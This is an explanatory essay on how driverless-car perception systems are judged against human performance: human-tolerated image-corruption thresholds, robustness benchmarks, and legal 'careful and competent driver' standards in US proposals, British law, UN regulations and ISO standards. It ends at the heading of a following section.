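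The idea came from an earlier experiment on a road scene, reported in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020). After the researchers added noise that a model of human vision rated as invisible, the object detector YOLOv4 misclassified a sign as a traffic light, but it also detected a car that it had missed in the clean image. A person would have seen no reason for either change.

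### Measuring how much a picture has changed

The setting on an image editor is a poor measure of damage. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one can wash it out. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the effect on each picture, using a formula called Visual Information Fidelity (VIF). It compares an altered picture with the original and estimates how much of the visual information survives. A score of 1 means that nothing was lost, and a higher score means that the alteration improved the picture. They defined visual change as

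$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

and set it to zero when the alteration improves the picture or is too faint for people to notice. In their examples, a brightened photograph of a car scores 0.507 and a badly out-of-focus one scores 0.985.

The formula suits alterations such as noise, blur and changes in brightness, which degrade the picture without changing what is in the scene. In 2020, Hu and colleagues wrote that their method did not yet cover alterations such as a pedestrian's change of clothes, so it could not have exposed the weakness that Koopman's team found with bright yellow clothing.

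Hu and colleagues started from a published checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision and chose eight alterations: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, random speckle (Gaussian noise), JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

### How much change people tolerate

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". A patch of visual noise between photographs limited further processing of the previous one. For each alteration, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs and had five people judge each photograph, which gave 80,000 answers in all. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so seeing a clear version could not help anyone recognize a degraded one.

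The researchers then sorted the altered pictures by amount of visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. The human-tolerated range includes all changes up to that point. They estimated one limit for accuracy ($t_c$) and another for consistency ($t_p$), which measures how often people gave the same answer for the altered picture as for the original.

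| Alteration | Limit for accuracy, $t_c$ | Limit for consistency, $t_p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifts in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People could still pick out cars in pictures after blur had removed most of the visual information, but colour jitter caused mistakes much sooner. The contrast figures look odd because answers began to change at 0.28 but accuracy held until 0.77. Perhaps about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, or perhaps the 0.28 figure is a fluke.

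### Two requirements

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, says that a model's accuracy $m$ on altered pictures within the human-tolerated range must be at least as high as on the originals:

$$m(\Delta_v \le t_c) \;\ge\; m(\text{originals})$$

The second, prediction-preservation, concerns the share $s$ of altered pictures to which the model gives the same label as it gave the original:

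$$s(\Delta_v \le t_p) \;\ge\; s(\Delta_v \le \varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a very small visual change. The requirement compares results across the whole range of changes with results on barely altered pictures, because few models keep every label even on those. Checking it doesn't require correct labels, so a carmaker could use any amount of unlabelled footage, and labelling errors like those in ImageNet would not matter.

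Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three photographs and six brightened copies. ResNet-50 correctly labels one of the three originals and two of the six copies. Its accuracy is a third on both sets, so it meets the first requirement. It fails the second because it keeps the label it gave the original on all three of the least altered copies, but on only five of the full six.

A model can therefore pass the first requirement while getting two in three pictures wrong, because the requirement compares the model only with itself. A detector that misses people in wheelchairs on a clear day would pass as long as it missed them no more often in frost. A minimum level of accuracy is still needed alongside these requirements.

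Each requirement also averages over the whole range. A model might do very well on lightly frosted pictures and badly on heavily frosted ones that people can still recognize, and the average would partly hide this.

### ResNet-50 and the burden of proof

To test ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 photographs and compared the model's accuracy on clean and noisy versions. It lost 0.0045 on average, or 0.45 of a percentage point, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass at 95% confidence, a model needs the upper end of the plausible range for its loss to be zero or less. For ResNet-50, the upper end was

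$$0.0045 + 1.645 \times 0.0061 \approx 0.0145 > 0$$

so it failed. It also failed on consistency, where the same sum gives about 0.0085.

These figures do not show that the noise made ResNet-50 less accurate, because the lower end of the range is $0.0045 - 0.0100 = -0.0055$, which would mean a slight improvement. A regulator who had to prove a loss from the same data would fail too. The result depends on who bears the burden of proof. This test puts it on the maker, but in a recall or a lawsuit, NHTSA or the injured person has to prove the defect.

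Putting the burden of proof on the maker seems right for a test done before a product goes on sale. The maker has the model and can reduce the uncertainty by running more pictures through it, which an outsider usually can't do. If batches 16 times as large cut the standard deviation to a quarter, the margin would shrink from 0.0100 to 0.0025. A loss of 0.0045 would then exceed the margin, so it would be established no matter who had to prove it.

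None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements at 95% confidence, but the test is stricter than the rule behind it. A model that loses no accuracy would pass only about one time in 20, however many pictures the maker used, because it would have to score clearly better on damaged pictures than on clean ones by chance. With the margin above, ResNet-50 would have needed to gain a full percentage point from the noise. Its accuracy on clean pictures was already 99.5%, so even a perfect score on the noisy ones might not have been enough.

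Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a new drug is no worse than an old one, so they state in advance a small loss they will accept. A tolerance of half a percentage point would make these requirements possible to meet, but somebody would have to justify that number.

The failures also varied widely in size. Models trained on ImageNet lost roughly 0.1 to 0.5 of a point in accuracy, and on a few alterations some of them kept their labels slightly more consistently than required. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry pictures, lost up to 8 points in accuracy and 10 in consistency. A maker could reasonably call only the ImageNet models' results near misses.

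The human side of the test also works against the maker. The human-tolerated range extends to the point where researchers can show that people perform worse, and a small study is less able to detect a decline than a large one. A study with few participants will therefore tend to produce a wider range, and so a requirement that is harder to meet.

A maker might also try to meet its burden by tuning the system to the test. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests software that looks for missing people in aerial photographs, prevents one way of doing this by setting each detector's confidence threshold once, on clean pictures, and keeping it fixed through all 28 test conditions. A maker that could adjust the threshold after seeing the corrupted pictures would report better results than its customers would get in the field.

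### ImageNet-C and its fixed severities

The usual test of this kind was ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took ImageNet's test photographs and applied 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, each at five levels of severity. They score a model on each corruption by adding up its error rates at the five levels and dividing by the total for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

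$$\text{corruption error} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{model}}_s}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_s}$$

ResNet-50's error rate across the 15 corruptions averages 76.7% of AlexNet's. Most of that improvement came from better object recognition in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that corruption caused about as many extra errors in ResNet-50 as in AlexNet.

AlexNet is a convenient baseline for ranking models but a poor one for deciding whether a product is good enough, since a model can beat it and still be far worse than a person. ImageNet-C's five severity levels aren't based on human vision either. When Hu and colleagues compared them with the ranges people tolerate, the levels went beyond the human range for brightness and stopped short of its limit for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost. The benchmark therefore counts errors on some brightness-altered pictures that people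 can't reliably read, and a model can score well on the other three corruptions without being tested on harder pictures that people can still read.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured these gaps more fully. They divided the scale of visual change into equal steps and found that ImageNet-C had a reasonable number of pictures in 59% of the steps for brightness but only 33% for motion blur. They then ran a larger human study with 7,718 participants and 14 alterations, in which people chose among 16 kinds of object instead of between car and not car.

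Instead of a pass mark, they plotted accuracy against visual change for people and for each of 21 models, and calculated

$$\text{human-relative index} = 1 - \frac{A_{h>m}}{A_h}$$

where $A_h$ is the area under the human curve and $A_{h>m}$ is the part of it that lies above the model's curve. A model that never does worse than people scores 1. On Gaussian noise, no model reached 1 for accuracy, although the best three overtook people once visual change passed 0.85. Blur left the widest gap.

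Shen and colleagues easily closed part of the gap by retraining a ResNet-50 on about 12,000 photographs that they had altered across the whole range. Its index for glass blur, the effect of looking through frosted glass, rose from 0.57 to 0.77. An injured person who needs to show a reasonable alternative design could cite a result like this, because retraining requires no new sensor or larger model.

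The researchers also found that some image differences matter to models but not to people. People did about equally well with Gaussian and uniform random noise, but most models did better with uniform noise. A carmaker that tested only with uniform noise would probably overestimate how well its model handles noise, and people looking at the images would not see why.

### Where people are a poor standard

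Hu and colleagues chose a viewing time of 200 milliseconds to make the comparison fair, since a classifier processes each picture only once. But a driver watches the road continuously, and a moving car stands out from its background. At 70 mph, a car travels about six metres in 200 milliseconds. People would probably tolerate more image damage with a longer look, so the published thresholds may be too lenient for a machine that does a driver's job.

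Quick human judgements are not especially accurate even on good pictures. In *Human peripheral blur is optimal for object recognition* (2018), people who took about half a second to decide whether a photograph contained a car were right 88.1% of the time, so it would be a mistake to treat the human answers as a gold standard. The ResNet-50 test used different pictures, so the two accuracies aren't directly comparable.

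The thresholds are also specific to one task and one kind of picture. Spotting a car in a photograph is easier than finding a child between two parked cars, and people might tolerate much less frost in the second task. The limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, and the limit for JPEG compression fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Hu and colleagues think that a carmaker could reuse its human data for road scenes from the same region, taken with cameras of the same resolution and quality. A camera that differed in either would require a new experiment, but the 5,000 glances at altered pictures for each alteration add up to only 1,000 seconds of viewing.

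A more basic problem is that machines now recognize some things better than people do. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests models on unfamiliar images, because the billions of web pictures that models now train on include plenty of blur and noise. They created six distortions designed to be unfamiliar, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and tested 58 models on them. For comparison, 19 people in a darkened laboratory viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds and could earn bonuses for accuracy.

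The best model did much better than the best person on three of the distortions and about as well on the other three, although people still did better on the most severe version of one. This seems to contradict the 2024 study, in which no model matched people over the whole range. The choice of distortions probably matters more than viewing time, which can't explain the difference because Li and colleagues gave people more than ten times as long. The earlier study found the largest gaps on blur, which the new set leaves out and which drivers encounter far more often than mosaics.

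Li and colleagues also compared which pictures people and models got wrong. The scores ran from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same mistakes and 0 means no more overlap than chance. A model can therefore match people overall and still fail on pictures that almost anyone would get right.

The rule requires the system to detect what a person can see, but doesn't specify what else it should detect. A failure inside the human-tolerated range counts against the design. A failure outside it may also be a defect if the car's own sensors, which can include ones people don't have, such as radar, had picked up enough to avoid it. For example, if a car with radar hits a stopped vehicle in thick fog, the rule doesn't excuse the maker just because no person would have seen the vehicle. The legal standard of the careful human driver raises a similar difficulty.

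### Object detection and driving

A driving system has to find objects as well as name them, which the 2022 method did not cover. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split the job in two:

$$\text{precision}_{\text{detection}} = \text{precision}_{\text{locating}} \times \text{precision}_{\text{naming, once located}}$$

People were tested on each part of the task separately, and a requirement was set for each part. The supplementary page *Reliability Requirements* explains that the part for which people tolerate the smaller range of alteration sets the limit for the whole task. The human data cover only two alterations, frost and brightness.

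Scoring location and recognition separately can show differences that don't appear in a single score. Two detectors had the same average precision for finding people, 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first scored 0.77 on the requirement for locating people and 0.84 on the requirement for recognizing them as people, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. The second might be the better choice for a car, which should avoid obstacles even when it can't identify them.

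Nobody appears to have published human-tolerated ranges for a driving task since then. Recent work on driving uses people less directly, or replaces them with another standard. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) scores detectors on bad-weather footage against every relevant object larger than 20 by 20 pixels that annotators could identify. The labels bring in a human standard, so a benchmark like this can't reward a system for seeing better than people. If fog hid a car from the annotators, a detector loses nothing by missing it and is marked down for a false alarm if it finds it.

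*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead allows a detector to miss up to 20% of objects. It adjusts the confidence threshold for each kind of weather, because with a single threshold the detector missed more than that in fog. Staying within the limit produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image. The limit is at least explicit, but 20% is no easier to justify than a severity level in ImageNet-C, and a car that braked for 117 false alarms per image would be undrivable.

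Comparing lidar with human eyesight makes little sense, because people don't see by timing laser pulses. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) instead uses the sensor's own specifications as the standard, and criticizes researchers for often testing with errors far larger than real sensors make. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* describes how the European car safety rating programme's 2026 tests add variations such as darkness, clutter and different target speeds, and measures how much these variations reduce the detection range of a radar and a camera on a test track.

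Stopping distance can also set the standard. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tests whether a car's perception becomes confident early enough, and stays confident, for the car to react safely. In one case, on a rainy night, confidence rose to about 0.68 and then fell as the car drew closer, which the study counts as unsafe. By this standard, the same detector could be good enough at 20 mph and defective at 70 mph, even though the pictures would look the same to a person.

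## The careful human driver as a legal yardstick, and who sets it

Hu and colleagues measured what people can recognise in a fifth of a second. The law has long compared drivers with a careful driver, and the comparison is more about conduct than eyesight. A careful driver who can see only 50 metres in fog slows down, so poor visibility seldom excuses hitting a stopped car. Legal scholars, the British Parliament and a United Nations forum have each proposed or adopted a version of this standard for machines. Most of them have left others to work out how quickly a careful driver brakes.

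### The computer driver

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose that US legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". Anyone injured by a computer driver's careless driving could then sue the manufacturer for negligence, much as they would sue a person. Widen and Koopman (2024) draft the statute in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*. Under it, a computer driver is negligent if a court or jury finds that it took less care than "an attentive and unimpaired Human Driver in similar circumstances".

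Suppose a driverless car misreads a red light as green and hits a pedestrian on a crossing. In a design-defect case, the pedestrian may need experts to explain the error or describe a better design. In a negligence case against a computer driver, the pedestrian would only need to show that the light was red and that an attentive person would have stopped, without explaining what went wrong inside the model. US courts generally treat breaking a traffic law without an excuse as negligence in itself, so the pedestrian might not have to argue what an attentive person would have done.

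Cost is one reason for the proposal. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, warns that using product liability for everyday crashes would probably break the court system, so he would reserve product liability for its more usual role. He also wants the manufacturer to pay because it is the party that can make the driving safer. Another reason is constitutional. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, and software that drives is arguably both a vehicle and a driver. Calling it a driver leaves questions of fault with the states.

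The existing rules for sharing blame would also carry over. Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics* gives an example based on a real robotaxi crash. A robotaxi turned left across traffic at night, having calculated that a speeding oncoming car would have to turn off the road. The car went straight, the robotaxi stopped in the car's lane, and they collided. The company blamed the speeding driver. A jury could agree and still assign part of the fault to the manufacturer, because a careful driver would have waited for the car to pass.

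The careful human driver is a harder yardstick to apply when a person and a computer share the driving. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) defines four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and rules for when responsibility passes between the computer and the person. Under these rules, no court could hold the person at fault for what happens in a short period after the computer hands back control. Without such rules, a manufacturer could use the complexity of the handover to avoid liability.

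It is unclear whether the imagined human driver in "similar circumstances" has the car's sensor data. A lidar on a robotaxi's roof may detect a child behind a parked car whom nobody in the driver's seat could see. The manufacturer is not negligent for ignoring that detection if the imagined driver has only eyes, but if the driver also has the lidar data, jurors have to judge a kind of driver they have no experience of.

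Manufacturers might also object that hindsight biases jurors. Jurors who know that a child ran out may decide that any careful driver would have expected it. Courts tolerate this problem when the defendant is a human driver, but a company with a large fleet would face it far more often than any one person. Each verdict would also cover only one crash, so engineers would learn little from it about how reliable a detector has to be.

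### Abbott's reasonable computer

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) also wants courts to judge computers in negligence, but to reduce the supplier's liability. Someone injured by a person usually has to show unreasonable conduct. Abbott argues that when a machine causes the same injury, its supplier faces strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. Suppose human drivers injure ten people a year, and courts find negligence in three of the cases. If driverless cars replace them and injure only five people, their makers have to compensate all five, so the total compensation rises even though injuries have halved.

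Abbott would hold a supplier liable only for negligence if the supplier can show that its computer is safer than a reasonable person. Courts would examine what the computer did, not its design. The supplier would still be liable when the computer acted unreasonably.

The premise looks overstated, because strict product liability still requires a defect, and proving one can be harder than proving careless driving. The braking theory in the Key Largo case survived only because Florida doesn't require proof of an alternative design. Widen and Koopman favour negligence partly because it would make ordinary claims easier for victims, while Abbott favours it because it would make them harder. Whether negligence makes claims easier or harder probably depends on the state and the crash.

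Abbott's entry condition, that a machine be safer than a reasonable person, is also hard to meet. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to typical drivers, so it does not by itself show that its cars meet the condition. On the concern that liability holds back safer machines, Abbott cites a forecast that driverless cars might otherwise not be widespread until mid-century. Waymo's fleet has grown to thousands of cars under existing law, although it might have grown faster under a lighter rule.

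Abbott's second, more radical step is to have courts judge people by what a computer would have done, once computers are safer than people and practical to use instead. Suppose a child steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. A computer that starts braking in half a second, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in under 20 metres. An attentive person who brakes just as hard but takes a second and a half to react hits the child at about 24 mph. Courts today might well find that person blameless. Abbott's rule would still allow people to drive, but it would hold this driver liable because a computer would have avoided the collision.

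Abbott argues that the law already holds people to a standard they can't meet, though this seems unfair. Courts hold a clumsy person to the standard of a reasonable one, and he uses the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's phrase "hasty and awkward" to describe all of us compared with a computer. His argument is consistent, but the standard would be hardest on people who can't afford an automated car, unless courts took "practical" to include price.

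In the last stage, courts would judge computers by the standard of other computers.

### "Careful and competent" in British and UN rules

Britain's careful-driver standard comes from the Road Traffic Act 1988, which Balcombe quotes in a presentation on defining bad driving. A person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what "a competent and careful driver" would do. The driving is dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver.

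The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same idea to machines. Before a car may drive itself on British roads, the Secretary of State for Transport must decide whether it can do so safely and legally, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Act requires that statement to aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety overall than there would be without the vehicles.

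The government published a draft on 17 June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles and chooses the lower option the Act allows, "equivalent to". Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for a machine with better sensors than a person. The department replied that this standard is already higher than the average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that nobody has defined a driver who is better than careful and competent. A higher standard would also go beyond international rules and could delay the vehicles and their benefits.

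The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has no large fleets yet, so they would cover too few miles to test such a figure, and the collision data would arrive only after a vehicle had been authorised. The department instead chose behaviours, saying that a vehicle should detect hazards proactively, adapt to road and weather, and recognise its own limits and have a strategy for when it may exceed them. A car that drove into fog without detecting that its cameras had degraded would fall short on all three.

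Another draft principle rules out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which addresses Koopman and Widen's worry about pedestrians. The last principle requires any human data used for comparison to represent unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers.

None of this yet determines whether a car may go on the road. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation ran until 9 September 2026 and the final statement is due before Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework.

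The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, at its session of 22–26 June (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The Department for Transport quotes the regulation's central requirement, that the system's "level of safety" be no lower than a competent and careful human driver's. Manufacturers must also have an audited system for managing safety, show that their tests are credible, record safety data and monitor their vehicles in use (UN News, 2026).

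Sources differ on when the regulation takes effect. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026, while the British government, writing just before the vote, expected early 2027. The later date seems more likely because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation.

The regulation calls its comparison with a human driver a "general concept", and countries are still working out what it means in practice. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal from May under which the manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the competent and careful level, using either a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviours. In effect, the manufacturer would set the standard by which the authority judges its car.

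National authorities may also define the careful driver differently. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering how to assess automated lane keeping, defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That group is far more select than drivers who have never been convicted of carelessness.

### Turning the careful driver into numbers

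An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It includes two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver, which authorities can use to decide whether a crash was preventable. If the modelled driver avoids the crash in simulation, the automated car should have avoided it too.

The first model reacts to a car cutting in from the next lane only when that car has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, so

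$$t_{\text{brake}} = t_{\text{drift}} + 0.4 + 0.75$$

and it brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second model predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the risk.

The first model brakes 1.15 seconds after it starts to react, however fast the other car moves sideways. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide is about 48 centimetres from the line when the model starts to react. A car drifting at 0.4 metres a second is just reaching the line when the model brakes, while one swerving at 1.5 metres a second is already about 1.25 metres over it.

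In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024), Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman checked both models against real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes, all cut-ins, from a US study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. They removed the driver's braking from each recording and let each model respond instead. If the driver had not reacted at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

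| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Compared with the human driver | Later in 27 | Earlier in 28 |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

All three crashes involved a car moving sideways quickly. The second model was jumpy, and once braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were closer to average drivers, or worse, than to careful ones. A model of a careful driver should therefore have braked somewhat earlier than they did. The sample is small, covers one kind of manoeuvre and excludes events involving distraction, but it is hard to see how these limitations could justify the first model.

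These errors change which failures count as defects. The first model classifies the three crashes as unpreventable, so an automated car could have them and still pass, even though ordinary drivers avoided all three. The second model might avoid a crash only because it had already braked for a harmless wobble, and an automated car would then fail for not doing the same.

Waymo tests its robotaxis against its own model of a careful driver, which Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) call NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. The model's reaction times and manoeuvres come from data on human drivers, but the modelled driver is never distracted by a phone or a child in the back seat, so nobody drives at that level all the time. When the researchers substituted this driver for the one who had to respond in reconstructed fatal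 collisions, the risk of serious injury fell by 84%.

Waymo tests its software in emergencies where another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and requires results at least as good as the model's. The tests use recorded or simulated sensor data, so they include perception errors. The model also has an advantage over any person, because Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best of the three outcomes.

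Waymo compares its software with a model of a careful human driver across groups of similar scenarios, defined by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. It does not require the software to beat the model in every variation, which Kusano and colleagues consider impractical. Because of the grouping, good results with cars cannot offset poor results with cyclists, but a single unusual failure can still be offset by good results elsewhere in its group.

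A model like this covers only the response to an emergency, but a careful driver may avoid the emergency altogether. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies Koopman's standard, a careful driver who adapts to the situation, to Waymo's Santa Monica crash. By that standard, the question is whether the car was cautious enough for a chaotic school drop-off, not how quickly it reacted. If a child appears 10 metres ahead, a driver travelling at 20 mph who takes one second to react hits the child at about 18 mph, while a driver travelling at 10 mph with the same one-second reaction time stops about four metres short.

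*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises current driver models for following fixed rules and handling only one to three road users at a time. It proposes learning a model from large amounts of recorded human driving. Such a model could handle busier scenes, but nobody could state exactly what it counts as careful, so the yardstick would lack a specification instead of the car. Many of the recorded drivers would also not be careful.

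A test can also use a braking limit as its yardstick instead of a human driver. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts hazards into the path of driving models, counts a collision as unavoidable only if braking at up to 8 metres per second squared along the car's path couldn't have prevented it. Unavoidable cases occurred only when the hazard was half a second ahead, where they made up 22% of one set of samples and 28% of the other. The driver in the first UN model would still have been reacting in most of the half-second cases, so a human yardstick would excuse many collisions that braking could have prevented.

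### Two standards for the risk that remains

The industry standard ISO 26262 deals mainly with parts and software that malfunction. A perception system can miss a pedestrian even when every component works as designed, and a second standard, ISO 21448, covers that case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains its terms. A "functional insufficiency" is a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can do, and a "triggering condition" is the circumstance in which that insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour. For a camera-based car, the insufficiency might be difficulty detecting low-contrast objects at a distance, and the triggering condition might be fog.

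The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them.

| | Safe behaviour | Dangerous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A stopped car in clear air | Low sun that blinds the camera |
| Unknown | An odd scene that nobody tested but the car handles | A weakness that nobody has found yet |

Developers reduce the known dangers by redesigning the system or restricting where it operates. They test to find unknown ones, and each scenario they discover moves from the bottom row to the top. They may stop when the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

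Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus, one with a flexible joint in the middle. The software detected the back half of the bus but ignored it and tracked the front half, so the robotaxi drove into the back. The danger was presumably unknown before the crash, but afterwards the company knew about it and had to address it.

Nobody can count unknown dangers, but developers can estimate how often new ones turn up. If a fleet drives $M$ miles without meeting one, the rate is below

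$$r < \frac{3}{M}$$

with about 95% confidence. Showing that new dangers appear less than once in 10 million miles therefore takes 30 million miles without any, and a large software update could undo part of that evidence.

Fixing dangers one at a time may also make little difference. Suppose 1,000 different scenes each defeat a car's perception, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Together they cause a failure every 100,000 miles. An engineer who fixes the problem for one scene still leaves the other 999, even though each of them is extremely rare.

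ISO 21448 doesn't set a threshold for unreasonable risk. It takes its definition of the term from ISO 26262, which refers to "valid societal moral concepts". Koopman and Widen also doubt ISO 21448's assumption that developers can complete the specification well enough before the vehicles go on the road.

ISO 34502, a standard for testing automated driving with scenarios, comes closer to defining which crashes are tolerable. Kusano and colleagues describe two kinds of target in its draft. Developers can set a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour, such as less than one instance in a given number of hours, or require the car to prevent any accident that a competent and careful driver, represented by a model, would have prevented. Under the second target, the tolerable crashes are those that were not reasonably foreseeable or that the model driver couldn't have prevented either.

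Under a maximum rate, the bus crash could be acceptable if such crashes were rare enough. Under the second kind of target it could not, because any competent driver avoids the back half of a bus. Foreseeability doesn't help the company either. "Unknown" in ISO 21448 depends on what the developers have found out, while "reasonably foreseeable" depends on what they should have expected. The company's engineers may not have known that their software would mishandle a jointed bus, but they should have expected to meet one in a city.

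### Who draws the line

Five kinds of body have a say in where an acceptable failure ends.

| Who decides | What it knows | Whom it answers to | When it rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Public opinion and general evidence on safety, little engineering | Voters | Years before a crash |
| Regulator | Companies' test and crash data, some of it secret | Ministers or the president, and the courts | Before use in Britain; mostly after failures appear in the US |
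| Standards committee | Engineering methods from many companies | National standards bodies, whose experts often work in the industry | Before or during design |
| Manufacturer | Nearly everything about its own system | Shareholders, then regulators and courts | Before release and at every update |
| Jury | One crash in detail, through opposing experts | Nobody, though judges can overturn a verdict | Often years after a crash |

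In the British and UN rules, the standard gets more precise as the people defining it get further from voters. Parliament wrote "careful and competent". The department proposed the minimum standard that Parliament allowed, and listed behaviours. Under Britain's proposal for the UN guidance, the manufacturer would explain what the phrase means for its own car. If it uses a model, its engineers choose the reaction time, and a difference of half a second can change whether a crash counts as preventable.

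Somebody outside the company has to be able to check the standard a manufacturer sets, even though manufacturers know the most and a legislature would be poorly suited to setting reaction times. Olleja and colleagues found the faults in the UN models because the models are printed in the regulation. Waymo has also published much of its method, but it chooses the scenarios and runs the tests itself. A regulator could require every company to publish its model driver and test it on the same recorded near-crashes, which would reveal lenient models without disclosing how the cars work.

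The manufacturer also declares the operational design domain, the conditions in which it claims the system is safe. If that domain excludes fog, failing to detect a car in fog falls outside the claim. Koopman and Widen object that this way of limiting safety was designed for machines with human operators. A pilot decides whether the weather is fit for flying, but a driverless car has to detect for itself that it is leaving its domain, and respond safely if fog closes in during a trip. A declared limit therefore excuses a perception failure only if the car can detect the limit and respond safely.

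Of the bodies in the table, a jury has the least technical knowledge and rules last. The Key Largo verdict came more than six years after the crash. But only a jury has to hear from the people who were hurt, and no company can choose the model driver the jury uses for comparison. A jury can also reject a standard that the whole industry follows.

### A mistake no person would make

A hypothetical fleet of robotaxis never speeds, tires or looks at a phone, and has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But once in 50 million miles, one of its cars fails to account for the back half of an articulated bus in clear daylight and drives into it.

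Under Widen and Koopman's test, the computer driver was clearly negligent because an attentive person would have stopped, and the fleet's record is no defence. Abbott's first stage should lead to the same result, because courts would still compare the computer with a reasonable person. His last stage might not, because the robotaxi could have behaved as a reasonable computer would if every leading system tracked vehicles the same way and made the same mistake. Systems could well share a mistake like this, since DenseNet-121 failed on nearly all of the photographs that researchers had chosen because they fooled a different classifier.

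In the British and UN wording, a "level of safety" could mean either the fleet's overall record, which passes, or its response to each situation, which doesn't. The Department for Transport's list of behaviours favours the second reading after a crash, when the government is considering a penalty. Before authorisation, the department infers that a vehicle which behaves like a careful driver in its tests will be as safe as one. Driving examiners can make that inference about people, because someone who passes the test in a small town will recognise an articulated bus in London even if the test didn't include one. A learned model might pass the same test and still mishandle an articulated bus.

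The careful human driver is a good standard for judging this failure after it happens, but a poor guide to finding it beforehand. Simulated emergencies would expose the fault only if someone had included such a bus. People rarely crash because they fail to notice half of a bus, so scenarios based on human crashes would probably leave it out. Waymo also draws on its own test drives and its engineers' knowledge of the system, which gives it a better chance of including one.

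The careful human driver is too lenient a standard when a machine can detect more than a person. If a robotaxi's lidar detects a child behind a parked car and the software discards the detection, an attentive human might have hit the child too. The computer driver would then not be negligent, and the British minimum would not clearly require better. The child's family could still bring a design-defect claim, because the car already had the information it needed. Widen and Koopman would allow that claim, but Abbott would bar it against suppliers whose computers are safer than a reasonable person, at least until courts began to compare computers with each other.

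## General-purpose models that read any image

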